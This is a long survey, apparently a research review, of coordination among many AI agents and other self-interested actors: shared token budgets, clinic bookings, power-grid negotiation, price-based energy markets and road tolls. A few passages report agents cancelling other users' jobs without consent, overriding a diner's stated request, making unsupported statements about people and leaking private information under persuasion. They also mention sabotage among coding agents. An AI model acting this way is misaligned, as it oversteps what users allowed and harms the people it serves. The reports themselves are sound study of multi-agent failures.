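The swings were almost twice as large with six Pro agents as with one, although both groups contained two types. Pro agents tended to make the same choice as each other, while Flash-Lite agents chose almost independently. Once Pro agents formed a majority, their shared choice became the losing one. Chong and colleagues ran each mixture only one to three times, so the small advantage of a single Pro agent could easily be due to chance. The losses in larger groups of Pro agents fit a result from simulated financial markets in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which reports that trading agents' actions become more correlated as their models become more capable.

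### Rewarding success can create variety

Hogg and Huberman (1991), in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, found a way for nearly identical agents to become varied without anyone assigning them different roles. Their agents choose between resources using outdated information. If the information is equally delayed for every agent, they all move to the resource that was better earlier and crowd it. The number of agents using each resource then oscillates or varies chaotically.

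Hogg and Huberman let the agents change strategy as well as resource. An agent is more likely to adopt a strategy if the agents already using it earn a large share of the total payoff. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, give an example with 100 strategies, each using information of a different age. At the start, 99 percent of agents use the most recent information available, and use of the two resources swings widely. As agents move to other strategies, they begin to react to different moments in the past, so their movements partly cancel out and the system settles.

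All these agents have the same objective but pursue it in different ways. May calculated that adding types at random tends to make a system less stable, but in Hogg and Huberman's system, variety stops the agents from all reacting in the same way. Hogg and Huberman also calculated the minimum variety needed for this.

Learning from rewards helped Hogg and Huberman's agents, but it hurt Johnson's when resources were scarce. One likely reason is that Johnson's agents could only learn how far to trust one kind of forecast, while Hogg and Huberman's could learn to use different information. Their payoffs also fell as a resource became too crowded, so they had no reason to prefer an overload.

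In a simulation with 5,000 agents, Youssefmir and Huberman saw sudden bursts of instability interrupt periods of calm. Many mixtures of strategies keep the system steady, so the agents drift among them until they reach one that makes it unstable. The rewards then restore the balance. When agents changed strategies more often, the system recovered faster from each burst, but the bursts were more frequent.

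## Teams in which each person has their own agent

The devices on the shared channel could not talk to each other. Assistants that work for different people usually can, so they might be able to settle their users' competing requests among themselves. Paliskara and colleagues tested this in 77 scenarios, in which researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared the machines that test their code, patients phoned a fully booked clinic, or groups of people placed a joint order or booking.

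The researchers gave the same requests to three arrangements of agents. In the first, a coordinator served every user. In the second, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. The third, a silent team, also had separate agents, but they could not message each other directly. The tests used up to five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the smaller Sonnet 5. All the agents in a team ran the same model and differed only in whom they served, so every extra agent was also a new agent type. The researchers plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

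### A shared token budget

Language models read and write text in small units called tokens, which users usually pay for. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs waiting to run overnight. The jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

| Researcher | Jobs | Tokens needed | Value before weighting | Message to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 separate jobs | 72 million | 0.4 each | Evidence for a launch decision on Monday |
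| Viktor | 10 runs | 54 million | 2.6 for the first, falling to 0.15 for the tenth | Needed for a paper, but later runs add less |
| Omar | 40 separate jobs | 72 million | 0.4 each | Routine checks, drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | 2 stages, the second needing the first | 90 million | 12 each | Can wait until Friday |

Every job starts automatically within the first 25 minutes. At their planned speed, the jobs together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the token budget lasts a little over five hours. But each researcher's jobs take 15 hours to finish. If no agent intervenes, jobs that never finish will use nearly all the tokens. Any agent can cancel or slow down anyone's jobs, and a log records who cancelled what.

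To score a run, Paliskara and colleagues multiply the value of each finished job by a weight for that researcher's priority and add up the results. They then divide the total by the highest total that the budget allows. The agents never see these numbers and have to judge importance from what the researchers tell them.

Suppose the weights are 3 for Nadia, 2 for Viktor, and 1 each for Omar and Rosa. The best plan finishes all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, and scores 64.3 points. If each researcher got a quarter of the budget, Nadia and Omar could finish 13 jobs each and Viktor 4. Rosa would finish nothing if her two stages are the same size, because the first would need 45 million tokens. The total would be 35.5 points, or 55 percent of the best. A low score can therefore result from an orderly, equal split of the budget as well as from disorder.

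| Share of the best possible value | Coordinator | Team with messages | Silent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

These are averages over scenarios with 4, 8 or 16 researchers. The exact values are somewhat arbitrary, so Paliskara and colleagues rescored the runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the same order of priority. The coordinator still beat the team in all 22 usable scenarios for Opus 5, and in 19 to 22 of the 25 for Sonnet 5.

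The researchers' objectives do conflict, because no plan can finish everyone's jobs. But much of the loss looks like miscoordination. The teams spent tokens on jobs that never finished, which helped nobody, when they could have used them for someone's work without taking anything from anyone else.

Some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. This interference is milder than the sabotage among the three coding agents, and runs with it usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Cancelling another user's job may improve the total when nobody has decided which jobs to drop, but that user might well object.

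### More users, fewer active agents

The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took at least one action on the jobs during the night fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82 to 25 percent. The number of active agents per team changed less, from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and from about 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6-sol, so a few agents managed the jobs in teams of either size.

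An inactive agent does not leave more for the others, because its user's jobs start anyway. Larger teams scored lower, and Paliskara and colleagues link this mainly to spending on jobs that never finished, but also to low participation and late starts. They think no agent took responsibility for setting priorities.

These results can't show whether the number of agents or the variety of their objectives caused the damage, because each added agent came with a new user and new jobs. The scenarios also differed by team size, with ten scenarios for teams of four users, eight for teams of eight and seven for teams of sixteen. A cleaner test would give four researchers one agent each, then four agents each, while keeping the jobs and the budget fixed. That would quadruple the number of agents without adding an objective.

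Tests of teams with a single goal suggest that adding agents can cause problems even when they are all of one type. In August 2026, Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together over 12 hours. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their proposed changes into the common code, and the share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, agents running these models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but most were neither merged nor closed.

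Newer models merged most of their changes, though Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a lot of shared code. The merge rate measures how well the agents fitted their work together, not the quality of that work, and all the games were bad.

Adding agents does less harm when they don't depend on each other's work. Anthropic also gave 45 agents a common forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The Mythos Preview team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were in code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw. When agents write one program together, one agent's mistake can spoil another's work,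 but that did not happen in this search.

*CooperBench* (2026) describes a "curse of coordination" in programming, where cooperating agents do much worse than one agent given the same total work. But collaboration does not always hurt. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, each with the same computing budget, and found that how well a single agent already did best predicted whether working together helped or hurt. Anthropic has also found that teams with a common goal, such as a simulated consultancy, reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent.

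### Code releases, clinic appointments and group dinners

In the code-release scenarios, four users each wanted a change merged before a deadline, but the machines that test code could not check every change in time. In the hardest scenario, the four changes needed 130 minutes of testing and only 105 were available, so the best plan was to drop the least important change. Across three scenarios, the teams achieved 81 percent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78 percent with Sonnet 5, compared with 92 and 93 percent for the coordinator. The coordinator almost always merged the more valuable of two changes first, while the teams did so less than half the time.

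The clinic had between 17 and 52 callers, each with their own agent. To get an urgent patient seen that day, an agent had to take a routine patient's appointment. Paliskara and colleagues counted a success only if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the routine patient got a new one. In half of the scenarios, each urgent patient's agent heard all the relevant facts in one call, while in the rest the facts were spread across several calls. For example, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to move next week's blood test. His daughter, speaking to a different agent about her inhaler, mentions that a dentist has just put him on an antibiotic. Because he is taking both drugs, he needs the test today.

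| Successful bookings | Coordinator, facts together | Team, facts together | Coordinator, facts scattered | Team, facts scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |

Scattered facts account for most of GPT-5.6-sol's gap but not for Opus 5's. In 80 percent of the cases with scattered facts that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run. Opus 5 agents tended to book the patient for a later day instead of cancelling the routine appointment. In the teams, many of those appointments were on another agent's list, and cancelling one required an extra confirmation, which may have made the agents more reluctant to cancel.

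Messages did not help much in the clinic. For four of the five models, teams that could not send messages did at least as well as teams that could. Opus 5 scored 81 percent without messages and 70 percent with them. Agents that could not send messages could still read each other's notes on a patient's record. With the token budget, which had no such notes, messages had raised Opus 5's score from 7 to 30 percent.

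Agents can fail to combine what they know even when they all want the same thing. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options and gave each agent only some of the facts, so that the facts known to all four pointed to the wrong option. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups running other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

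The fourth setting covered group meals and trips for 4, 8 or 16 people. In each scenario, one person made a specific request, and the study measured whether the final order or booking respected it. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius has coeliac disease and left a note asking the group not to buy the expensive gluten-free dishes for him. He is happy with a salad and potatoes if the others can eat properly. Following his wishes brings the bill to $91.90.

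The coordinator respected such requests 88 percent of the time with Opus 5 and 75 percent with Sonnet 5, while the teams respected them 44 and 37 percent of the time. Conflicting objectives can't explain the difference in Darius's case, because his request leaves more money for everyone else.

Timing explains much of the failure. An agent receives messages only when it finishes its current turn, so it can place the order before reading what a colleague has sent. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94 to 99 percent of the teams' completed orders, but had seen it in only 47 to 67 percent. Agents that had seen the request respected it about twice as often as those that hadn't. The agents that missed it could have checked their message history at any time.

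The agents also edited each other's choices. In 65 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the model, at least one edit went against the request, and one Sonnet 5 run had 519 such edits. In more than half of the Claude runs, an agent made an unsupported statement about a person. An Opus 5 model identified these statements, and nobody checked its judgments against human judgments. Paliskara and colleagues do not claim that either behavior caused the poor results.

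### Which remedies worked

No single remedy worked everywhere, because the teams failed in different ways.

| Setting | Remedy | Measure | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code release | A lead, a stated priority order and an instruction to drop the last change | Share of best possible value | 81% → 97% | 78% → 97% |
| Clinic | Three instructions on booking urgent patients | Successful bookings | 71% → 95% | 65% → 92% |
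| Group orders | No ordering while messages are unread | Failed runs that succeeded when repeated | 46% → 73% | 30% → 62% |

For the token budget, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. The lead raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. It helped both when it could only give advice and when it had sole control of the jobs. This fits the idea that the teams lacked someone to set priorities. When told to rank jobs strictly by value, the lead and its team beat the coordinator in scenarios with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. The researchers had to discard many of the Sonnet 5 runs with a lead because of service errors, including more than half in some tests.

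Appointing a lead without written guidance reduced the value achieved in the hardest code-release scenario from 65 to 38 percent with Opus 5 and from 55 to 44 percent with Sonnet 5. The teams needed to know which change mattered most. When the researchers gave every agent the release manager's priority order and appointed no lead, Opus 5 teams reached 97 percent. Sonnet 5 teams reached 67 percent, which rose to 95 percent when they were also told to drop the last change on the list. Each figure comes from at most five runs.

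In the clinic, the most effective instructions told agents not to offer an urgent patient only advice or a later date, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. For Opus 5, the rule about urgent patients seems to have mattered most, since three sets of instructions that included it scored within two points of each other. But by design, nearly every urgent patient in the scenarios should be seen that day, and an agent loses no points directly for giving an appointment to someone who could have waited, so the same strictness might cause problems in a real clinic.

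For group orders, letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference, because the lead could still order before reading its messages. Blocking the order until the agent had read them worked much better. With the block, 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when run again, compared with 46 percent without it. Written house rules helped less than the coordinator did. Agents were told not to change another person's items without asking that person's assistant, but more than 90 percent of the edits that broke someone's request came before any message from that assistant.

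Several of these improved teams beat the coordinator, but they had help that the coordinator did not. The coordinator in the code-release test did not have the priority order, and the clinic coordinator did not have the extra instructions. In the token-budget test, the lead was told not to give everyone an equal share, while the coordinator was only asked to "do your best for everyone". A coordinator with the same help might have done just as well.

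The priority order and the clinic's rules also determined whose request came first, which nobody had decided for the three coding agents. The release manager had the authority to decide that one programmer's change would miss the deadline, and the clinic had already decided to put urgent patients before routine ones. The block on group orders didn't require anyone to choose between requests, because the agents only had to find out what Darius wanted.

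### How well one agent serves many people

A coordinator removes the need for messages, but it still has to keep track of several people who want different things. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 26 models on this. In one task, up to ten colleagues gave instructions to a single agent, which was told to follow the more senior person when instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6-sol met 94 percent of the requirements when the instructions were compatible and 87 percent when they conflicted. GLM-5.3, the best model overall, fell from 94 to 91 percent.

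Conflict may not explain all of this drop. Yang and colleagues repeated the conflicting tasks with only the most senior person's instructions. GPT-5.2 scored almost the same and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse, which suggests that those tasks were harder even without the conflict. Two weaker models improved, by 6 and 11 points, so the other users' requests were probably a distraction for them.

Arranging meetings gave clearer evidence. The agent had to find a time that suited all required attendees, and even GLM-5.3 managed this in only 80 percent of cases. In a second version with the same calendars and constraints, a single organiser answered for everybody from their calendars, and success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models tested. Dealing with separate people was therefore a large part of the difficulty, although those four models are now old.

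Scheduling also became harder as groups grew. In *ORG-AGENT*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, arranged meetings for groups of 2 to 10 users. Its success rate fell by about 4.6 percentage points for each additional user. The loss shrank to 1.7 points per user when they had the model divide each task into steps, work out which steps depended on others, and keep an organised record of what each person had said.

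Newer models should handle larger groups. In tests by Paliskara and colleagues, the coordinator still far outperformed the teams when there were sixteen researchers, and it handled every caller in the clinic. But on the token budget it achieved only 64 percent of the possible value with Opus 5 and 32 percent with Sonnet 5. The clinic scenarios also favoured the coordinator somewhat, because Paliskara and colleagues had selected ones in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80 percent success. This selection made the losses from coordination easier to see, but it excluded clinics that would overwhelm a single agent.

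A coordinator that receives information from every user can also reveal to one user what another wanted to keep private. Yang and colleagues had agents guard information that only some users were allowed to see, while other users tried to persuade the agents to reveal it. Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 percent in the first round of conversation to 91.1 percent in the tenth. GPT-5.6-sol revealed almost nothing, but it gave authorised users what they asked for only 60 percent of the time. Separate agents may also leak information, but each starts with access only to its own user's private information.

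The token-budget test also relied on the researchers' own accounts of how important their jobs were. Rosa might not have admitted that Friday was soon enough if she had expected a coordinator to put her last. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that many shared workspaces will form without planning, and that there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a coordinator or team lead.

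## A cost agent and a resilience agent running one power grid

A company that runs a local power grid can appoint a coordinator, but the programs that control its equipment may come from different developers, who may not want to reveal how their programs weigh one goal against another. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested whether language-model agents could settle conflicts between such programs while keeping their objectives private. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026), one agent tried to keep costs down and the other to preserve reserves of fuel and stored energy. Both controlled the same two diesel generators and two batteries on a simulated grid.

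### The two objectives

Let *D* be the total output of the diesel generators, *S* the output of the solar panels and *B* the output of the batteries, with *B* negative when the batteries are charging. At each moment the cost agent tries to minimise

*C* = −λ(*D* + *S* + *B*) + *cD* + λ̄*B*,

where λ is the current price of electricity from the wider grid, λ̄ is its average over the day, and *c* is the cost of generating with diesel. Each unit of local power saves a purchase at λ, but diesel costs money and the formula charges battery power at the average grid price. A unit of diesel power therefore saves λ − *c*, and a unit of battery power saves λ − λ̄.

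The resilience agent tries to minimise

*R* = *D* + *B*.

It wants the generators off and the batteries charging. The agents don't disagree about solar power.

Poudel and colleagues ran every trial on the 19th hour of the day, when grid power was expensive and the agents disagreed about all four devices.

| | Diesel generators | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Cost agent's ideal | 0.6 MW | Discharging at 0.34 MW |
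| Resilience agent's ideal | Off | Charging at 0.34 MW |
| Midpoint | 0.3 MW | Idle |

Both agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. One software tool calculated an agent's ideal settings. The language model chose how much to concede, and a second tool used ordinary optimisation to find the counter-offer of that size that would hurt the agent's objective least.

### Three ways to agree

In the first procedure, direct negotiation, the two agents exchanged offers and explanations. In the second, a mediator agent collected their offers and proposed compromises, giving more weight to whichever agent had conceded more. In the third, a program replaced the mediator and calculated a weighted average of the offers by a fixed formula.

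Poudel and colleagues show one trial of each procedure. Direct negotiation ended after 5 rounds with the generators off and the batteries discharging at about 0.24 MW. With a mediator, the agents agreed after 9 rounds. Under the fixed formula, they still disagreed after 10 rounds, and the program imposed its last weighted average. The resilience agent had conceded less and less, and never switched from charging the batteries to discharging them.

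Over 20 trials, the three procedures led to similar average settings, with little diesel use and a modest battery discharge. Scores in the table run from 0, an agent's worst outcome, to 1, its ideal.

| Average score | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening offers | 0.50 | 0.50 |

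Both agents did better with direct negotiation than with the fixed formula. With the mediator, the resilience agent got its best average, but the cost agent did hardly better than at the midpoint.

Poudel and colleagues report that direct negotiation wasted least but varied most between trials and shared the compromise least evenly. Yet the two agents' average scores differed by only 0.07 under direct negotiation, compared with 0.12 under the mediator, so the uneven results must have favoured different agents in different trials. A company that negotiated every hour might accept this, because the unfairness would partly even out. The variation would be a bigger problem if a single bad hour could leave the grid without reserves.

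### Why it pays to open high

The fixed formula adapts one that Reiman, Sadnan and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theoretic Orchestration for Cooperation among Power Distribution System*, designed for conventional grid programs. It is meant to reward flexibility. In the first round every agent has a weight of 1, so the result is the plain average of the opening offers. After that, an agent's weight is

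*w* = (distance from its opening offer to the last result) / (distance from its current offer to the last result).

An agent that halves its distance from the last result doubles its weight.

Suppose the agents control one battery. The cost agent opens at +0.3 MW, meaning discharge, and the resilience agent at −0.3 MW. The first result is 0. The cost agent then concedes to +0.1, which gives it a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and the resilience agent concedes to −0.2, for a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The new result is

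(3 × 0.1 − 1.5 × 0.2) / 4.5 = 0.

The result stays at 0 however much either agent concedes, as long as neither crosses 0. Moving closer increases an agent's weight but reduces the distance over which that weight acts, and the two effects cancel exactly. An agent that crosses 0 moves the result away from what it wants. Concessions on a single battery can therefore end the talks sooner, but they can't get the agent a better result.

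The opening offer affects the result. If the battery can handle 0.6 MW and the cost agent opens at +0.6, the first result is +0.15 and stays there through all later concessions. An agent whose real target is +0.3 has therefore gained by overstating its request. The resilience agent can cancel the gain by opening at −0.6, but then neither opening is much evidence of the agent's real target.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, studied rules that average requests with fixed weights. They proved that if all the agents want different results, then in any equilibrium where agents don't randomise, at most one stops short of the most extreme request allowed, and that agent gets exactly what it wants. Suppose one agent wants +0.3, the other wants +0.1, and requests can range from −0.6 to +0.6. Honest requests average +0.2. In equilibrium, the first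 agent asks for +0.6, the second asks for −0.4, and the result is +0.1. The second agent gets its target because that target is closer to the middle of the range.

The laboratory's trials couldn't reveal this behaviour. Poudel and colleagues instructed the cost agent to open with its true ideal, and in the hour they chose, both agents' ideals already put every disputed device at one of its limits, so neither agent had room to exaggerate. An agent would have had room in an hour when it wanted a battery to run at half power.

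### Trading diesel for battery power

With one battery, any change that helps one agent hurts the other. With several devices, the agents can trade, provided they value the devices differently. The resilience agent values a megawatt of diesel and a megawatt of battery power equally, but the cost agent usually doesn't. By a rough estimate from the published scores, battery power saved the cost agent about seven times as much per megawatt as diesel. This assumes that direct negotiation usually ended with the generators off, as it did in the trial shown.

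Suppose the agents start from the midpoint, switch off the 0.3 MW of diesel, and discharge the batteries at 0.2 MW instead. The resilience agent gains because *R* falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The cost agent gains because 0.2 MW of battery power is worth as much to it as 1.4 MW of diesel. In this hour, running the generators at all is wasteful as long as the batteries can discharge faster.

The fixed formula can produce such trades because it measures distance across all the devices together. Suppose the grid has one diesel generator and one battery. The cost agent first requests 0.6 MW of diesel and 0.3 MW of battery discharge, while the resilience agent requests no diesel and 0.3 MW of charging. The first result is 0.3 MW of diesel and an idle battery. The cost agent then cuts its diesel request to 0.3 MW, and the other requests stay the same. The cost agent's weight rises to 1.41, and the result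 shifts to 0.18 MW of diesel and 0.05 MW of discharge. The cost agent has given up diesel and gained influence over the battery. *R* falls from 0.30 to 0.23, so the resilience agent is better off too.

The cost agent's messages show the same pattern. In Poudel and colleagues' sample exchange, its first counter-offer cut its diesel request by 44 percent and its battery request by only 7 percent. *From Modular ADMS to Plug-and-Play Ops* (Reiman and Mukherjee, 2026) describes this as a built-in incentive for developers, whose programs do best when they press for the settings that most affect their objectives and give way on the others.

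### What two agents and one hour leave open

Changes that help both agents are easy to find here because there are only two objectives and four disputed devices. With more objectives, changes that help every agent would generally become rarer, as in Wendel's calculation.

Extra copies would also affect the fixed formula. On a single battery, the result is the average of all the opening offers, however many agents take part, unless someone crosses it. A second resilience agent opening at −0.3 MW would move the result from 0 to −0.1, although it brought no new objective. Registering a program twice can therefore be advantageous, as in a VCG auction. If the third agent were instead a new type that aimed to limit battery wear and opened at 0, the result would not change. The study had one agent of each type, so it can't show how language-model agents would respond to extra copies, or whether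 direct negotiation would still work among ten agents.

The single hour matters because a battery carries energy from one hour to the next. In the day-long simulation, the resilience agent filled the batteries within a few hours and then left them idle. Poudel and colleagues reset them to half full for the trials so that the agents would disagree about charging. Discharging at the agreed 0.24 MW would empty half-full batteries in less than six hours, and the agents might negotiate differently as the reserve ran down. They could also make deals that span several hours. When grid power is cheap, the cost agent also wants to charge the batteries, so the conflict largely disappears.

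### Putting a price on reserves

The company could avoid negotiation by setting a price *v* on each unit of reserve and having one program minimise *C* + *vR*. Suppose diesel saves $10 per megawatt-hour and battery power saves $70. With *v* below $10, the program would run everything at full power. Between $10 and $70, it would switch off the generators and fully discharge the batteries, and above $70 it would charge them as fast as possible. The agents negotiated a partial discharge, which would not be the single best choice at any price. Negotiating agents still have to weigh reserves against cost, but the result depends partly on how readily each one gives way.

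The same laboratory had tried control by price almost twenty years earlier, in a field trial on Washington State's Olympic Peninsula where the devices' own bids set the price. *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) describes a market that ran every five minutes from early 2006 to March 2007. It included 112 homes, though only about a quarter had contracts with real-time prices. Five municipal water pumps, an office building with backup generators and a small turbine also took part, along with some simulated generators. The devices were in different places, but the market treated them as if one power line with limited capacity supplied them all.

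A thermostat on a real-time contract worked out its own bid. In summer the rule was

bid = *P* + *kσ*(*T* − *T*₀)/(*T*₁ − *T*₀),

where *P* is the average price over the past 24 hours and *σ* its standard deviation, *T* is the room temperature, *T*₀ the temperature the resident wants and *T*₁ the upper limit. The factor *k* came from a comfort setting that the resident picked from a list. If the average price is $75 per megawatt-hour, *σ* is $25 and *k* is 2, a room at 24 degrees with a target of 22 and a limit of 26 bids $100. The air conditioner runs if the market price is $90 and waits if it is $110.

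When the line had spare capacity, the market price was close to the regional wholesale price. When demand reached the limit, the price rose until enough low bidders waited or it was worthwhile to start a generator. Residents paid from an account that the project had filled with real money, and they kept what was left.

The market also protected a scarce reserve, as the resilience agent tried to do. Environmental permits allowed the diesel generators to run for only about 100 hours a year, so the project added a premium to each of their offers. The generators then ran only when the price was high enough to justify using some of those hours.

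### How much the market reduced peaks

Hammerstrom and colleagues estimate that the market reduced peak load by about 5 percent when they limited the line to 750 kW, and by up to 20 percent at 500 kW. With power from local generators included, peak flow through the line fell by an average of 19 and 30 percent, respectively. In more than 100,000 rounds of bidding, the line exceeded its limit once, by 20 kW for five minutes. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's web page on the trial gives different figures, a sustained reduction of 15 percent and up to 50 percent for as long as three days.

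Household devices probably contributed only a small part of this reduction. The project could control about 75 kW of home appliances, while total demand peaked above 1,200 kW. Much of the reduction must have come from the pumps and from buildings that switched to their own generators. The estimates also depend on how much power the devices would have used at an average price, which Hammerstrom and colleagues calculated from the bids.

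The market worked less well in severe cold, when few homes were warm enough to wait for heat. After the project relaxed the limit at the end of one cold week, demand stayed above its estimated normal level for nearly half a day. Homes on a simpler contract that charged more at fixed times of day had the lowest average peaks. That higher rate applied every day, whether or not the line was full, while real-time prices rose only when needed.

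### When devices respond together

A market can also make devices act at the same time. *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (Nazir and Hiskens, 2017) simulated 1,000 air conditioners that bid in much the same way. After several hours of high prices, nearly all the rooms were warm. When the price fell sharply, the air conditioners competed to switch on, and total demand then swung up and down, repeatedly hitting the line's limit.

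Giving the rooms different target temperatures did not help, because each bid depended on how far a room was from its own target, and those distances still moved together. Nazir and Hiskens say one cause of the swings is too little variety in the bid curves, which set how much more a device will pay as its room warms. Even a few groups with similar curves could produce the swings. So users can want quite different temperatures while their devices still behave like a single type.

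### Later trials

In 2013 the laboratory and the utility AEP Ohio ran a similar market for home air conditioners. In *AEP Ohio gridSMART Demonstration Project Real-Time Pricing Demonstration Analysis*, Widergren, Subbarao and colleagues (2014) estimated from simulations that if 35 percent of homes took part, peak load would fall by about 5 percent during a 3.5-hour system-wide peak and by nearly 8 percent during a two-hour local one. Participants' bills were about 5 percent lower than those of comparable households, partly because of incentive payments. In two-hour tests, 4 percent of participants overrode their thermostats, and in four-hour tests, 10 percent did.

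The tests' frequent periods of artificially high prices made the air conditioners less responsive to ordinary price changes, probably because the thermostats compared each price with recent ones.

More recent trials in California mostly send prices to devices without asking for bids. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *CalFlexHub Final TAC Meeting* (2026) summarises tests at 95 sites between late 2022 and early 2026. When prices were high, thermostats reduced the load they controlled by 28 to 75 percent, and electric-car chargers reduced theirs by 25 to 45 percent. These percentages apply to individual devices, so they can't be compared with the Olympic Peninsula's figures for a whole power line.

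In another Californian pilot, Southern California Edison worked with companies whose machine-learning agents scheduled customers' equipment according to the next day's hourly prices. The Public Advocates Office's *Final Evaluation Reports of the Dynamic Rate Pilots* (2026) found no consistent or large change in electricity use, although the companies reported that their agents responded to the prices. The pilot had only 38 participants, and the price differences may have been too small to outweigh customers' comfort.

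The agents may also have had conflicting incentives. Customers still paid their ordinary bills every month, but they could also earn a refund at the end of the year, based on a second calculation that used the hourly prices. The evaluators think the companies may have concentrated on reducing the monthly bill that customers saw. Nine of the 22 customers with usable records were on course for a refund.

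## Drivers who value time and money differently

A price on electricity changes people's behaviour only to the extent that they care about the money, and some care more than others. Mathematicians have worked out how such differences affect road traffic, and on which networks they never raise the total cost. In their models, each driver takes the route that costs that driver least in time and tolls, so the results also apply to software that chooses routes this way.

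### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel between the same two places. A wide road always takes 1 minute, and a narrow road takes *x*/1000 minutes when *x* drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it, and together they spend 1,000 minutes. If 500 took the wide road, the other 500 would need half a minute each, and the total would be 750 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3, the worst possible on any network where each road's delay rises in a straight line with its traffic.

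The loss arises because each driver ignores the delay they cause others. Variety causes none of it, since all these drivers are of one type. When 500 drivers are on the narrow road, one more adds a thousandth of a minute to each of their trips, or half a minute altogether. If every driver values a minute at $1, a $0.50 toll on the narrow road makes them take this delay into account. With 500 drivers on that road, half a minute plus the toll is then as bad for each driver as a minute on the wide road. No other toll gives the best split. At $0.40, for example, 600 drivers would use the narrow road.

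Now suppose half the drivers value a minute at $1 and half at $3. Saving half a minute is worth $0.50 to the first group and $1.50 to the second, so any toll between those amounts sends the first group to the wide road and the second to the narrow one. The authority has more room for error because no driver values a minute at between $1 and $3. If the drivers' values were spread evenly over that range, the toll would have to be exactly $1.

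| | Minutes spent | Value of that time |
|---|---|---|
| No toll | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| A coordinator sends 500 random drivers to each road | 750 | $1,500 |
| A toll between $0.50 and $1.50 | 750 | $1,250 |

The toll does better than the coordinator because it puts the drivers who value time most on the faster road, without anyone having to ask drivers how much they value it.

The toll within that range determines who benefits. At $0.50, the drivers who value time most each lose $2 in time and tolls instead of $3, and the others lose $1 as before. At $1.50, no driver is better off than without a toll, and the authority collects the entire gain of $750. When all drivers value time at $1, they gain only if the authority returns the toll revenue.

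### Tolls on larger networks

Charging each driver for the delay they cause is harder when drivers value time and money differently. In *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003) explain that the usual method would then require different tolls for different types of driver on the same road, so the authority would need to know each driver's type. They proved that a single toll per road is enough to minimise total travel time if all drivers share an origin and a destination and care at least a little about money. Their proof doesn't give a way to find these tolls, but a computer can find them efficiently if the number of types is limited and each added driver increases a road's delay by at least as much as the one before. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos (2004) extended the result to drivers with different origins and destinations in *Edge Pricing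 of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*.

These tolls can be expensive. In a short survey, *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing* (2003), Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden report that for most populations, including uniform ones, the drivers' combined cost in time and tolls can be arbitrarily many times their travel time, depending on the network. This matters less if the authority can return the money, for example in equal payments to all drivers.

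### When variety lowers the total cost

Cole, Lianeas and Nikolova (2017), in *When Does Diversity of User Preferences Improve Outcomes in Selfish Routing?*, asked whether a varied population does better than a uniform one. They measure a driver's cost as

time + *r* × money,

where *r* is the number of minutes the driver would give up to save $1. They add up these costs for a varied population and compare the total with that of an equally large population in which everyone has the average *r*. Drivers who value a minute at $1 and $3 have an *r* of 1 and 1/3. If there are equally many of each, the average is 2/3, so the matching uniform population values a minute at $1.50 rather than $2. The same formula can describe drivers who differ in how much they dislike unpredictable delays.

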